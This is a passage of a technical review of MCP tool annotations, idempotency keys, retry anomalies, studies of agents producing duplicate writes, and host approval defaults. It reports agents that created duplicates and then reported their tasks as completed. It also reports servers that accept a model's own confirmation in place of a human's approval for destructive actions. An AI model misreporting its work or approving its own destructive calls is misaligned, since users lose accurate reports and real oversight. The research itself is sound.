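| ask for a refund | the payment is reversed | A3, orphaned compensation: a refund of a payment that never happened |

Trofimov and Novikov count an unconditional refund as anomaly A3 even if the payment did go through, because the software requested the refund without knowing the outcome. A refund tool that first checks for the payment avoids the anomaly. In a conventional database transaction, an unknown outcome is temporary because the participants run a recovery protocol to settle it. An independent tool runs no such protocol, so the outcome can stay unknown permanently.

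The next four anomalies have other causes:

- A4, uncompensated residue: an abandoned task leaves an effect behind, like the non-refundable flight.
- A5, premature externalization: an effect goes out before the task is settled, like the offer letter sent before approval.
- A6, contaminated speculation: a completed action depends on an effect that someone later withdraws, as when invitations name a room whose reservation another branch of the task then cancels.
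- A7, conflicting externalization: two independent agents change the same thing in an uncontrolled order, for instance by publishing incompatible updates to one file.

An idempotent tool rules out A1, because a second payment call would have no effect. It rules out A2 and A3 only if the reply to the repeated call shows what happened. A second call to `delete_ticket` might return "ticket not found", but the server would send the same reply if the ticket number had been wrong from the start. The MCP hint covers the state of the world after the second call, not the reply.

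Trofimov and Novikov found that the annotations don't fully express any of the capabilities needed to deal with the eight anomalies, and that only A1 gets limited support, from the idempotent hint. MCP's separate extension for long-running tasks provides part of the evidence needed to deal with A1 and A2, because the server returns an identifier that the client can use to check the task's status later. But the reply containing the identifier can also get lost, and without it the agent still can't check whether its request went through.

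### A flag and a key

Support against A1 is limited because the hint is only a flag. If the tracker's author leaves `idempotentHint` at false for `add_comment`, the agent knows that repeating the call may be harmful, but it has no safe way to try again. An idempotency key provides one. It is an identifier for one intended action, which the caller sends with every attempt:

1. The agent calls `add_comment` with the text "Refund sent" and the key `c-81`.
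2. The server adds the comment and stores the key together with its reply.
3. The reply gets lost.
4. The agent makes the same call again, with the key `c-81`.
5. The server finds the key, adds nothing and returns the stored reply.

If the first request never arrived, the server adds the comment when it receives the second. If the first is stuck in a queue, the server acts on whichever copy arrives first, and the other has no effect. Li proves that repeating a call with the same key until a reply arrives produces exactly one effect in all these cases, provided the server carries out the call for each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats. The agent can still add the same comment twice on purpose by using a new key.

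The idempotent flag does not indicate whether a tool accepts an idempotency key. If the key is optional, calls without one still create duplicates. An annotation has to hold for all arguments, so an honest author must leave the flag at false, even though a careful agent could retry safely by reusing the same key. If the key is required, the tool counts as idempotent, because "the same arguments" now include the same key. Trofimov and Novikov note that a tool can declare its key only in its input schema, where a host has no standard way to find it.

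Someone also has to decide which calls count as the same attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current time period. If the period is an hour, a call at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 get different keys, so the server may carry out both. If the agent means to add two identical comments within the same hour, they get the same key and the second is never added.

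Pan (2026), in *Agent-First Tool API*, computes the idempotency key from selected arguments and by default returns the first result to matching calls for 24 hours. This prevents a retried `ticket.create` from opening a second ticket. But if two customers report the same fault on the same day and the selected arguments match, the second customer gets no ticket. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns that identifying calls by their content can suppress writes that the task requires. It also finds that identifiers supplied by the model alone are unreliable, and notes that no key prevents a write that was wrong the first time. Li advises letting the host create one key for each intended action and reuse it for every retry.

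Preventing duplicates is also different from finding out what happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model outputs through an agent's software and made it crash at chosen points. In one configuration, the target system ignored repeated keys, but the software did not check with it after a crash. The 100 crashes that came just after an effect produced no duplicates, but the software classified all 100 outcomes as unknown because it was designed to report an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of repeating it. By Li's argument, repeating each call with the same key would have settled the outcome, as long as the target returned its original reply.

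### A colleague reopens the ticket

`close_ticket` needs no key to be idempotent, and its author can truthfully label it so. But the definition concerns two identical calls in a row, and on a shared tracker something can happen between them:

| Time | Event | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | the agent closes the ticket, but the reply gets lost | closed |
| 10:01 | the customer phones, and a colleague reopens the ticket | open |
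| 10:02 | the agent repeats its call | closed |

The idempotent label is correct and the agent relied on it, yet the second call undid the colleague's decision to reopen the ticket. The company's e-mail rule also sends the customer a second message that the ticket is closed. If c stands for closing and r for reopening, the label guarantees that closing the ticket twice in a row, do(c, do(c, s)), has the same result as closing it once, do(c, s). Because the colleague reopened the ticket between the two calls, the retry leads to do(c, do(r, do(c, s))). The label doesn't guarantee that this matches the state the colleague left, do(r, do(c, s)).

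A key would preserve the colleague's decision, because the server would recognise the second call as a repeat and leave the ticket open. But the agent would then receive the stored reply from 10:00 and wrongly conclude that the ticket is closed.

Another remedy is a conditional write, which the server carries out only if the current state meets a condition. One of the operations in Xu's tests changes a case's status only if the case still has a specified earlier status. Such a condition wouldn't help here, because the ticket is open at 10:02 just as it was before the first call. It would help to check a version number that goes up with every change. Suppose the agent asks the server to close the ticket only if it is at version 7. Closing it raises the number to 8 and reopening it raises it to 9, so the server refuses the retry. The server would also refuse if no colleague had intervened,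 since the ticket would be at version 8. Either way, the agent has to read the ticket to find out what happened, but it hasn't overridden anyone.

### Changing only the interface

Wang tested how much such guarantees matter in practice with a benchmark called AFT-Bench. In each matched pair of runs, the task, the underlying system, its starting state, the injected fault and the model were the same, and only the tool interface differed. The three models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and each of the following comparisons had 72 pairs:

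| Fault | Outcome measured | Reduction with the stronger interface | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| the system carries out the action, but the reply gets lost | duplicate effects | 56.9 percentage points | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| the data or the agent's permissions change before it acts | unsafe writes | 50.0 percentage points | 30.6 to 68.1 |

The second fault resembles the reopened ticket. With the stronger interface, an outdated or unauthorised write could be refused, and Wang counted the refusal as correct when the task's rules required it.

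These results do not show that a label such as `idempotentHint: true` would have the same benefit, because the software around the model enforced the guarantees only in the runs with the stronger interface. A system that ignores repeated requests cannot produce duplicates this way, whatever the model does. The 56.9 points therefore largely reflect how often the models would otherwise have repeated a completed action. The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models, perhaps because it repeated fewer calls in the first place.

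Wang injected the faults, so the figures don't show how often such problems occur in real use. The tasks ran mostly in synthetic environments. In a repeat with a persistent database, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicate effects and three unsafe writes, while the stronger ones led to none.

### What agents do after a timeout

Kovalenko and Redchych cite Li's study as evidence that leading models often repeat writes. The study examined the agents' own behaviour on a larger scale, in 25,930 runs with nine models on six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and a ticket tracker. Li injected faults into the services and counted duplicates from a record of every effect that took place.

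The six strongest models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked whether a write had gone through before repeating it. This kept duplicates to 0.5% of runs when the service had carried out the write and only the reply was lost. When the request was still under way, the same habit led to duplicates in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the write still created a duplicate, almost always because they had allowed for the documented delay in reading new data but not for the delay of the request itself.

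When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates appeared in 74% of runs. Kovalenko and Redchych summarise both figures as agents repeating a write, but in these runs the agent made one call and received one report of success, so it had no sign of a problem. Only a key sent with the first request could have prevented the duplicate.

Agents created duplicates less often when they could not look up a write afterwards (13% of runs with faults) than when they could look it up but it accepted no key (about 30%). When they had no way to check, the agents usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew the answer. Otherwise they trusted a lookup result that was sometimes out of date.

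The agents never saw any annotations in these tests. Li gave them to a guard, a layer of software between the agent and the services that checked before letting a write through again. The guard had the read-only, destructive and idempotent hints, and also information that MCP annotations lack, such as how to look up each write and how long to wait before doing so. Li ran four of the models with and without the guard, first on services where only 2 of the 11 non-idempotent kinds of write accepted a key and then on services where all of them did. The table shows the percentage of runs with a duplicate:

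| Fault | Few keys, agent alone | Few keys, guard | Keys everywhere, agent alone | Keys everywhere, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reply lost after a timeout | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| error reported despite success | 21 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| request still under way | 61 | 68 | 9 | 7 |
| request delivered twice | 74 | 74 | 7 | 0 |

The guard's information was enough when checking could reveal what had happened, but it could not replace a key in the other two cases. When requests were still under way, the information made one model worse. After the guard announced that it would check before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator less often, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

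Keys worked largely because, in 98% of runs with faults, the agents used them without being told to. Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

Long waits worked less well than keys with the guard. When requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to arrive, waiting an hour before checking produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per run. Keys with the guard did so in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half. Li therefore proposes that MCP add a standard key argument for tools that are not idempotent.

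These rates may understate the problem, because every task ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for the faults that checking can resolve, mostly among the weaker models. Users would often not have noticed the duplicates, because in the main experiment the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where it had produced a duplicate.

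## How often tools are annotated, and how accurately they are described

An idempotent hint can help an agent after a timeout only if the tool's author has set it correctly, and the same is true of the other three hints. The fourth premise of the substitution argument is that the annotations are true, so it matters how many tools have annotations and how many of those annotations match the code. Several research groups counted annotations in 2026, but most of the evidence on accuracy concerns the tools' text descriptions.

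In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledged that many servers have no annotations at all. They gave no figure.

### A census of remote servers

For the largest count, Trofimov and Novikov copied the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026, when this public list held 18,688 distinct servers. They did not examine the roughly half that had no network address, because that would have meant installing and running the servers' code. They sent a `tools/list` request to each of the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They recorded which of the four fields each tool's definition contained, but did not call any tool.

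One publisher, registered as io.github.pipeworx-io, ran 1,274 of the servers and supplied 45.0% of the tools, all with all four fields set. Leaving it out changes most of the results:

| Share of tools | All | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| at least one field set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| all four fields set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| no annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
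| `destructiveHint` set on a tool not marked read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| of these, marked destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The last two rows hardly change, and they show that the destructive hint contributes little in practice. Authors set it on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on tools that they also marked read-only, where the schema gives it no meaning. It applies to only 12.9% of all tools. On 3.1% it is true, which is the default, so a client that follows the schema would treat these tools the same way without it. On the remaining 9.8% the author sets it to false, declaring that the tool may change things but only by adding to them. Only these labels, such as the one on the tracker's `add_comment`, give an agent frame axioms that it would otherwise lack.

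The 3.1% is also no estimate of how many tools can destroy something, because the census did not examine what tools without annotations do.

Developers who use annotations usually don't give all their tools the same settings. Among servers with several tools and at least one annotation, 76.7% had more than one combination of settings. But in a typical server that used annotations, the most common combination covered about four fifths of the tools.

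### Local servers and popular projects

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where a census over the network cannot reach them. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the registry's 7,258 servers that users can install from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 195 worked; 150 failed to start or to complete the opening exchange of messages, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable.

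The working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Afsar also ran the same program on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers. Sixteen of these worked, and 41.5% of the tools on those 16 had no annotations. Afsar concludes that hand-picked samples make annotations look more common than they are.

Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. An earlier run had found four servers that annotated only some of their tools, and Afsar estimates that such servers make up at most about 1.5% of the population. This pattern suggests that server authors decide about annotations once for the whole server instead of tool by tool.

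It also makes percentages of tools unstable. The largest server in the sample had 300 tools, or 11% of the total, so one author's decision could move the result by 11 percentage points. The hand-picked set is much more sensitive because it has only 16 servers, so one or two large ones could account for much of the difference from the random draw. Counting servers instead of tools avoids this problem. In the random draw, 63% of servers had no annotations.

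*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer annotations. Its sample was 100 projects, chosen by searching GitHub for MCP servers, ranking them by GitHub stars and screening the results by hand. Of the 1,856 tools in these projects, 325 (17.5%) had annotations. Every tool had a name, a description and an input schema, so developers had filled in the required fields and mostly skipped the optional ones. The descriptions seldom made up for the missing annotations. About 65% stated only the tool's basic function, and 7% included security restrictions or warnings against misuse.

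### Why the figures differ

| Source | Servers | Tools | With annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | remote servers in the registry that responded | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| the same, without the largest publisher | the same | about 54,000 | 52.8% |
| Afsar, hand-picked | 16 reference and popular servers | about 200 | 58.5% |
| Afsar, random | 195 local servers from npm | 2,766 | 41.2% |
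| Shi, Fu and colleagues | 100 popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 17.5% |

These results are compatible because they describe different populations. The census covered servers run for others to use over the network, while Afsar's sample covered packages that users install themselves, many of which may never have been updated after release. Neither includes local servers written in Python, the language of many MCP projects.

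The low figure for popular GitHub projects is harder to explain, since Afsar found more annotations in a set that included popular servers. One possible reason is that Afsar's set also included reference servers, which Afsar says usually have annotations. Ranking by stars also favours older projects, which have had more time to collect them, and servers written before annotations were introduced in March 2025 would have them only if someone added them later. Shi, Fu and colleagues also excluded projects that generate their tool definitions while running, and these can easily fill in four more fields. These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies tested them.

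Coverage may also be rising, because the companies that run large directories now require annotations. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, missing annotations account for 30% of rejected submissions.

All of these figures count each tool once, however often agents call it. A company whose agents use three well-maintained servers may find annotations on every call, while a user who relies on an old but popular project may never see one. A tool picked at random has about a one in two chance of having any annotation if it is on a remote server outside the largest publisher's collection, and about two in five if it is on a local server from npm.

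### Which annotations can be false

An author who chooses a field's cautious value cannot be wrong, because that value rules nothing out. Only four settings make a claim that the code can contradict:

- `readOnlyHint: true`
- `destructiveHint: false`, on a tool that is not read-only
- `idempotentHint: true`, on a tool that is not read-only
- `openWorldHint: false`

A researcher could measure accuracy directly by sampling tools with at least one of these settings and comparing each claim with the code or with what happens during a call. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Trofimov and Novikov note that their census recorded only declarations, and that comparing them with behaviour would require analysing the servers' code.

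The closest available evidence is *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of approval steps. Its figures imply that servers declare at least 5% of destructive tools, and perhaps more than 10%, to be read-only or non-destructive. A more useful figure for a host would be the share of tools with these reassuring labels that are destructive, which can be very different. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tools are destructive, and 500 tools have a reassuring label, including five of the destructive ones. Then 5% of the destructive tools are mislabelled, but only 1% of the reassuring labels are on destructive tools.

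The companies that review tools before listing them must see many wrong labels, but they have published no error rate. OpenAI tells developers that "incorrect or missing action labels" are a common cause of rejection, but does not say how many were incorrect and how many were missing. A developer's forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes a notice that one or more annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior".

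### Comparing descriptions with code

Much more is known about the accuracy of text descriptions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, treat a tool T as a pair consisting of a description D and code C. The description comprises the tool's name, input schema and text. They write Φ for what the tool is for and Ψ for its effects on its environment, and distinguish what the description claims from what the code actually does. A tool has a description-code inconsistency (DCI) under this condition:

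DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

In words, either the tool's function differs from the one described, or the code has an effect that the description does not mention. The second condition does not apply in reverse, so a description may mention effects that never occur, as a list of effects may in a type-and-effect system.

An effect in Ψ_act but not in Ψ_claim is the kind of omission that leads to false predictions under the STRIPS rule.

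Shi, Zhang and colleagues divide undeclared effects into three types, which they illustrate with a tool described as "Search local files by name". The tool might use a lot of resources by first indexing the whole disk, change stored state by opening the searched folder to every user of the machine, or leak data by sending the search term to a remote server. They also define four types of mismatched function: the code does more than the description states, does less, does something else, or can't be compared with the description because the description is too vague.

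### How the detector works

The team built a program called DCIChecker, which examines a server's Python code without running it:

1. It finds the places where the code registers tools, and extracts each tool's description.
2. It follows the tool's function calls through the project's own code, up to three levels deep, and collects the code it finds. It also lists sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions.
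3. It gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks whether they are consistent.
4. It separately asks the model whether they are inconsistent.
5. If the two answers differ, a third prompt presents the reasons for both and asks for a decision.

The model's answer depended heavily on the wording of the question, so steps 3 and 4 are not redundant. On 400 real tools that the team checked by hand, asking only about consistency found 47% of the inconsistent tools. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full procedure found 97.5% of the inconsistent tools, and only 4.0% of the tools it flagged were consistent.

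The figure of 97.5% is too favourable for the full data because of how the team chose the 400 tools. DCIChecker had flagged half of them and passed the other half. Two researchers checked each tool, and a third settled disagreements. They found that DCIChecker had wrongly flagged eight tools and wrongly passed five. In the full data, however, it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If five in every 200 passed tools are inconsistent there too, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistent tools and found about 83% of the total. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five errors.

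### What it found

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of these, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to audit. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of them, or 11.2%. Correcting for false positives and false negatives would raise the total to about 2,200, or 13%.

About a third of the servers (35%) had at least one flagged tool, but 60% of the flagged tools came from just 183 servers that each had three or more.

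Most of the inconsistencies had little to do with the frame problem. The main fault was a mismatched function in 75.2% of cases, and the most common type of inconsistency, at 35.4%, was a description of a capability that the code lacked. An agent that relies on such a description may fail at its task, but it does not necessarily change anything by accident.

Undeclared side effects were the main fault in the other 24.8%, about 470 tools or just under 3% of those audited. The true share is probably higher, because each tool was counted only under its main fault, and a tool with a mismatched function may also have undeclared side effects.

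Three of the cases that the team describes show how the text descriptions relate to annotations:

| Description | What the code does | Would correct annotations reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| saves generated server code to a file | also changes the file's permissions so that anyone on the machine can run it | no, since the tool is not read-only in either case |
| converts a local PDF file to Markdown, a text format | uploads the file to an outside service | partly, through `openWorldHint: true` |
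| submits an order to an exchange after the user approves it | submits the order without asking | no, since no field covers approval |

The first tool is the closest example of the frame problem. An agent would reasonably assume that saving a file leaves its permissions at their usual setting, and nothing in the description suggests otherwise.

An earlier study covered more servers but provides weaker evidence about what agents see. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, compared the code of 10,240 servers with their documentation and found substantial mismatches in about 13% of them. The documentation consisted of files such as the README, a project's introductory page for human readers. A host normally gives the model the tool definitions, not the README. For example, the documentation of one stock-trading server left out the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`.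 If the server offers these as tools, an agent will still find both names in the tool list. The 13% therefore measures something different from the similar figure of 11.2% reported by Shi, Zhang and colleagues.

### From descriptions to annotations

Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested text descriptions, not annotations. D does not include the four hints, and DCIChecker did not compare them with the code. A tool's description can also be accurate when its annotations are wrong, or the reverse. If the tracker's author describes `delete_ticket` as deleting a ticket but marks it read-only by mistake, the description matches the code but the annotation is false. The file-saving tool has an incomplete description, but its author could still annotate it correctly.

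It is therefore unclear whether annotations are wrong more or less often than descriptions. Annotations leave less room for error. The most common fault in the descriptions was listing a feature the tool lacked, which can't happen in a true-or-false field about side effects. Similarly, "not read-only" is an accurate label for the file-saving tool, even though it leaves out the change to permissions.

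Tool authors are less likely to notice a false annotation than a false description. If a description promises a feature that does not exist, agents will call the tool and fail, and users may complain. A tool wrongly marked as read-only works just as before, except that the host may stop asking for confirmation, and few users will report that as a fault.

### How honest authors get labels wrong

Some labels are wrong by accident, because annotations were set in bulk. In the census, roughly four out of five tools from the largest publisher were labelled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. This may well be correct for most of them, since many tools only look things up. But if the labels came from a template, one wrong value in it could produce thousands of wrong labels. StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, says in *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) that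 it derives the labels for all its tools from a field that records each action's effects. This keeps the labels consistent with the field, but they will still be wrong if someone fills in the field incorrectly.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in text descriptions. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of those tools had the server's most common type of fault. They suggest that shared templates and habits explain this.

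Other authors infer the annotation from the tool's name. The server directory Glama shows the code of an automated test that requires every tool whose name begins with "get", "list" or "search" to be marked read-only. This is a sensible way to catch missing annotations on most tools, but the test doesn't check what the tool does. A tool called `get_or_create_label`, which creates a label if none exists, would pass only if it were falsely marked read-only.

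A correct label can also become false when the code changes. Suppose the tracker's vendor wants to show when somebody last viewed each ticket. A programmer adds one line to the function that loads tickets, and `get_ticket` now writes to the database on every call. The annotation is in a different part of the code, so the programmer may never see it, and a host that has already approved the server may not detect the change. Li, Ma and colleagues use nearly the same example, a tool that looks up user profiles and also updates the time of last access.

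Shi, Zhang and colleagues traced the calls of 9,975 tools and found that 37% relied on other functions in the same project, and 15% did so through a chain that reached DCIChecker's limit of three levels. Anyone who edits one of those functions can change what a tool does without opening the file that contains its label.

Some evidence suggests that server authors rarely revise their descriptions. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 89 days and found that the descriptions of only 8.6% changed. These were the registry's short descriptions of whole servers, not of individual tools. An unchanged description may also still be up to date, because the code may not have changed either.

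The last source of error is the definitions, which can leave even a careful author who has just read the code unsure which label is correct. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) labelled the 128 functions of a set of simulated services that researchers use to test language models. They settled most questions by running each function in many different states and comparing the state before and after. This showed whether the function changed anything and whether a second identical call changed anything more. By this test, 49 functions were writes.

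Whether a write was "destructive" remained a matter of judgement. Kovalenko and Redchych defined the word more fully than the MCP schema does, as an effect that reaches a third party or cannot be undone. The two researchers and two Claude models then labelled the functions independently, and all four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Both models but neither human counted overwriting a file's content as destructive, and the reverse was true of removing an empty folder.

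The command `mv`, which moves or renames a file, shows how unstable such judgements can be. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych cite it as an example of how error-prone handwritten labels are, because they had marked it as destructive in an earlier set. In the new round, one of the two again marked it as destructive, because the file disappears from its old location. The other three annotators disagreed. The study counts a function as destructive if any annotator does, so `mv` again received the label that the paper cites as a mistake.

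## When a host can rely on a server's annotations

Some annotations are false, and a host usually cannot tell which, because it receives a tool's label without its code. The fourth premise of the substitution argument is therefore false as a claim about all servers. But a host can act on a label without being certain of it if it has enough reason to believe the server's author. How much reason it needs depends on what it would do differently because of the label.

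### The trust rule and its origin

Yao and colleagues quote the MCP specification's rule that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". In internet standards, "MUST" allows no exceptions, unlike the "SHOULD NOT" that 37signals and its critics argued about. But the rule lets each client decide which servers to trust.

The rule settled an argument recounted in the March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it had no reason to trust. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who, according to the unofficial MCP Blog (2026), wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display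 title. The compromise was to call every field a hint, require clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client make exceptions based on its judgement of the server.

According to the March 2026 post, most clients trust a server once somebody has installed it. A host normally calls only installed servers, so the rule excludes almost none of them. The post suggests graduated trust instead, in which a host trusts a company's own servers more than an unknown server from the internet. A company has the most reason to believe the labels on its own servers, but it also needs those labels least, because its administrators could list the safe tools in the host's settings.

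Popularity is a poor guide to an unfamiliar server, though people often rely on it. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses and found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses. Among projects of similar size and age, those with more stars did somewhat better. The scan looked for problems such as missing authentication, not false annotations, but stars are probably no better a guide to whether a server's labels are accurate.

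### Labels that add caution and labels that remove it

The answer to Spahr-Summers's question depends on the label. Suppose an unknown server marks `delete_ticket` as destructive, and a host that normally runs tools without asking the user asks first because of the label. If the label is false, the worst result is one needless question. But if the server marks `delete_ticket` as read-only, and a host that normally asks runs it without asking, the user can lose a ticket if the label is false.

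A label that makes the host more careful is therefore useful from anyone, while a label that makes it less careful is useful only if the host believes it. Each of the four fields has one value of each kind:

| Field | Value that adds caution | Value that removes caution |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false: ask before the call | true: run it without asking |
| `destructiveHint` | true: show a warning | false: leave the warning out |
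| `idempotentHint` | false: check before repeating the call | true: repeat it after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | true: examine the output for untrusted content | false: examine it less closely |

The values in the right-hand column are the same four that the code can contradict, because a host can skip a precaution only when a label rules something out.

The cautious values are also the defaults, so setting them explicitly helps only with hosts that treat a missing annotation less cautiously than the schema specifies. Even with those hosts, if a server marks all its tools as destructive, users will see so many warnings that they may stop reading them.

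The maintainers draw the same distinction in their March 2026 post, where they propose asking whether each new annotation needs trust to be useful. A display title doesn't, because the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen. The maintainers disagree with Hosmer on this point. A read-only hint does need trust, because skipping the confirmation makes sense only if one believes the hint.

The maintainers also ask whether a proposal is really a hint or a contract. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, they want the guarantee to come from access control or the software that runs the tool, not from a label. By this test, `readOnlyHint: true` looks like a contract, even though the protocol calls it a hint. They add that hints work best when they remain useful even if some servers get them wrong. Whether the read-only hint remains useful depends on how many servers get it wrong.

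### How many false labels a host can tolerate

An example with invented numbers shows how far a host can rely on a read-only label. Suppose that asking the user does 1 unit of harm, in time and annoyance, and that a harmful call made without approval does 100. Of every 1,000 tools, 50 are harmful and 950 are harmless, and developers have labelled 855 of the harmless ones (90%) read-only. Suppose also that a user who is asked always stops a harmful call.

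Without labels, the host should ask every time, because a call without approval has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 1 for the question. With labels, the answer depends on how many of the 50 harmful tools are also labelled read-only:

| Harmful tools labelled read-only | Number per 1,000 tools | Risk that a labelled tool is harmful | Expected cost of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
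| 2% | 1 | 1/856 ≈ 0.12% | 0.12 |
| 17% | 8.6 | 8.6/863.6 ≈ 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 50 | 50/905 ≈ 5.5% | 5.5 |

In the first row, the host can skip the question because the expected loss from not asking is much less than 1. In the last row, it should ask. The two options break even when about 17% of harmful tools have the label. If all harmful tools have it, the chance that a labeled tool is harmful is slightly above the 5% for all tools, because only 90% of harmless tools have the label.

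In general, let p be the share of tools that are harmful, r the share of harmless tools with the label, and C the cost of a harmful call relative to a question. The host can skip the question if the share of harmful tools with the label is below

q* = (1 − p) · r / (p · (C − 1))

With the numbers above, this is 0.95 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 99) ≈ 0.17.

The limit depends heavily on the cost of harm, falling to 1.7% if a harmful call costs 1,000 instead of 100. A host might therefore accept a server's read-only label for a tool that works on draft notes, but still ask for confirmation before using one that works on a company's accounts.

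The limit also depends on how often honest authors label their harmless tools. If they label only 30% of them instead of 90%, there are fewer true labels to offset the false ones, and the limit falls from 17% to about 6%. Such a low rate is a realistic concern because many servers have no annotations at all.

Judging by the figures of Yao and colleagues, between 5% and somewhat more than 10% of destructive tools seem to have a reassuring label, either read-only or non-destructive. A host could tolerate that rate if 90% of harmless tools were labelled, but if only 30% were, the rate would be close to or above the most it could tolerate. An average over all servers is also a poor guide to any particular one. An average of 10% could come from many careful authors with hardly any false labels and a few careless ones with mostly false labels. A host that can tell these authors apart should treat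 them differently.

### What hosts do by default

In November 2026, Yao and colleagues published a comparison of 41 popular open-source hosts. It covered 25 applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 software kits for building agents. For each host, an AI coding agent traced an ordinary MCP call through the source code to see whether anything paused it to wait for a person. A second agent from another company repeated the analysis for 20 of the hosts and got the same result each time.

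| Default for an ordinary tool call | Applications | Software kits |
|---|---|---|
| asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| decides from the annotations | 1 | 0 |
| lets a language model decide | 1 | 0 |
| no approval step | 16 | 16 |

Annotations thus play a small part in most hosts. The one application that decides from them is Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. It asks unless the tool is marked either read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. For the ticket tracker and an e-mail tool, this gives:

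| Tool | Annotations | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket` | read-only, non-destructive | runs it |
| `add_comment` | non-destructive, closed-world | runs it |
| `close_ticket` | destructive, closed-world | asks |
| sending an e-mail | non-destructive, open-world | asks |
| a tool without annotations | none | asks |

This rule solves the problem of the irreversible e-mail, but it relies on the closed-world label, which depends on what each tool's author considers a closed domain. If a company's tracker e-mails customers about new comments, the host still runs `add_comment` without asking the user, because the label describes only the tool's own code.

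Among the seven applications that ask, the code editor VS Code makes an exception for tools labeled read-only. A destructive label mattered only in Codex CLI and possibly in Qwen Code, where a language model decides whether to ask. The other hosts either asked anyway or ignored the label. Yao and colleagues confirmed this on a small test server whose tool for deleting notes was labeled destructive. The application opencode and four software kits deleted the requested note without asking.

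The sample leaves out the best-known commercial products. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer mode treats every tool without a read-only hint as a write tool and asks the user to confirm writes by default. Yao and colleagues also used documentation to classify seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor. Adding these applications lowered the share of unapproved combinations in the comparison below.

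### Who asks the user

A server can also request approval itself through an MCP mechanism called elicitation, in which the server sends a question and the host shows it to the user. Yao and colleagues therefore examined servers as well. They took 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and used a program to flag tools whose names, annotations, descriptions or code suggested they were destructive. Two language models reviewed the code of 366 flagged tools, with a third to settle disagreements, and classified 269 as destructive. A tool counted as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

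About 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side, including an estimate for tools that the program missed. Another 9% require only a confirmation that the model can supply without a person, for example by setting a `confirm` argument to true.

Even servers that ask the user for confirmation often proceed without the user's answer. In the sample, 168 tools ask the user by default before a destructive action. If the host cannot show the question, 30 of them go ahead, 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead, and only 38 refuse. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined do not gate them. The server cannot check whether a person has approved the call, because the protocol gives the host no way to declare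 it.

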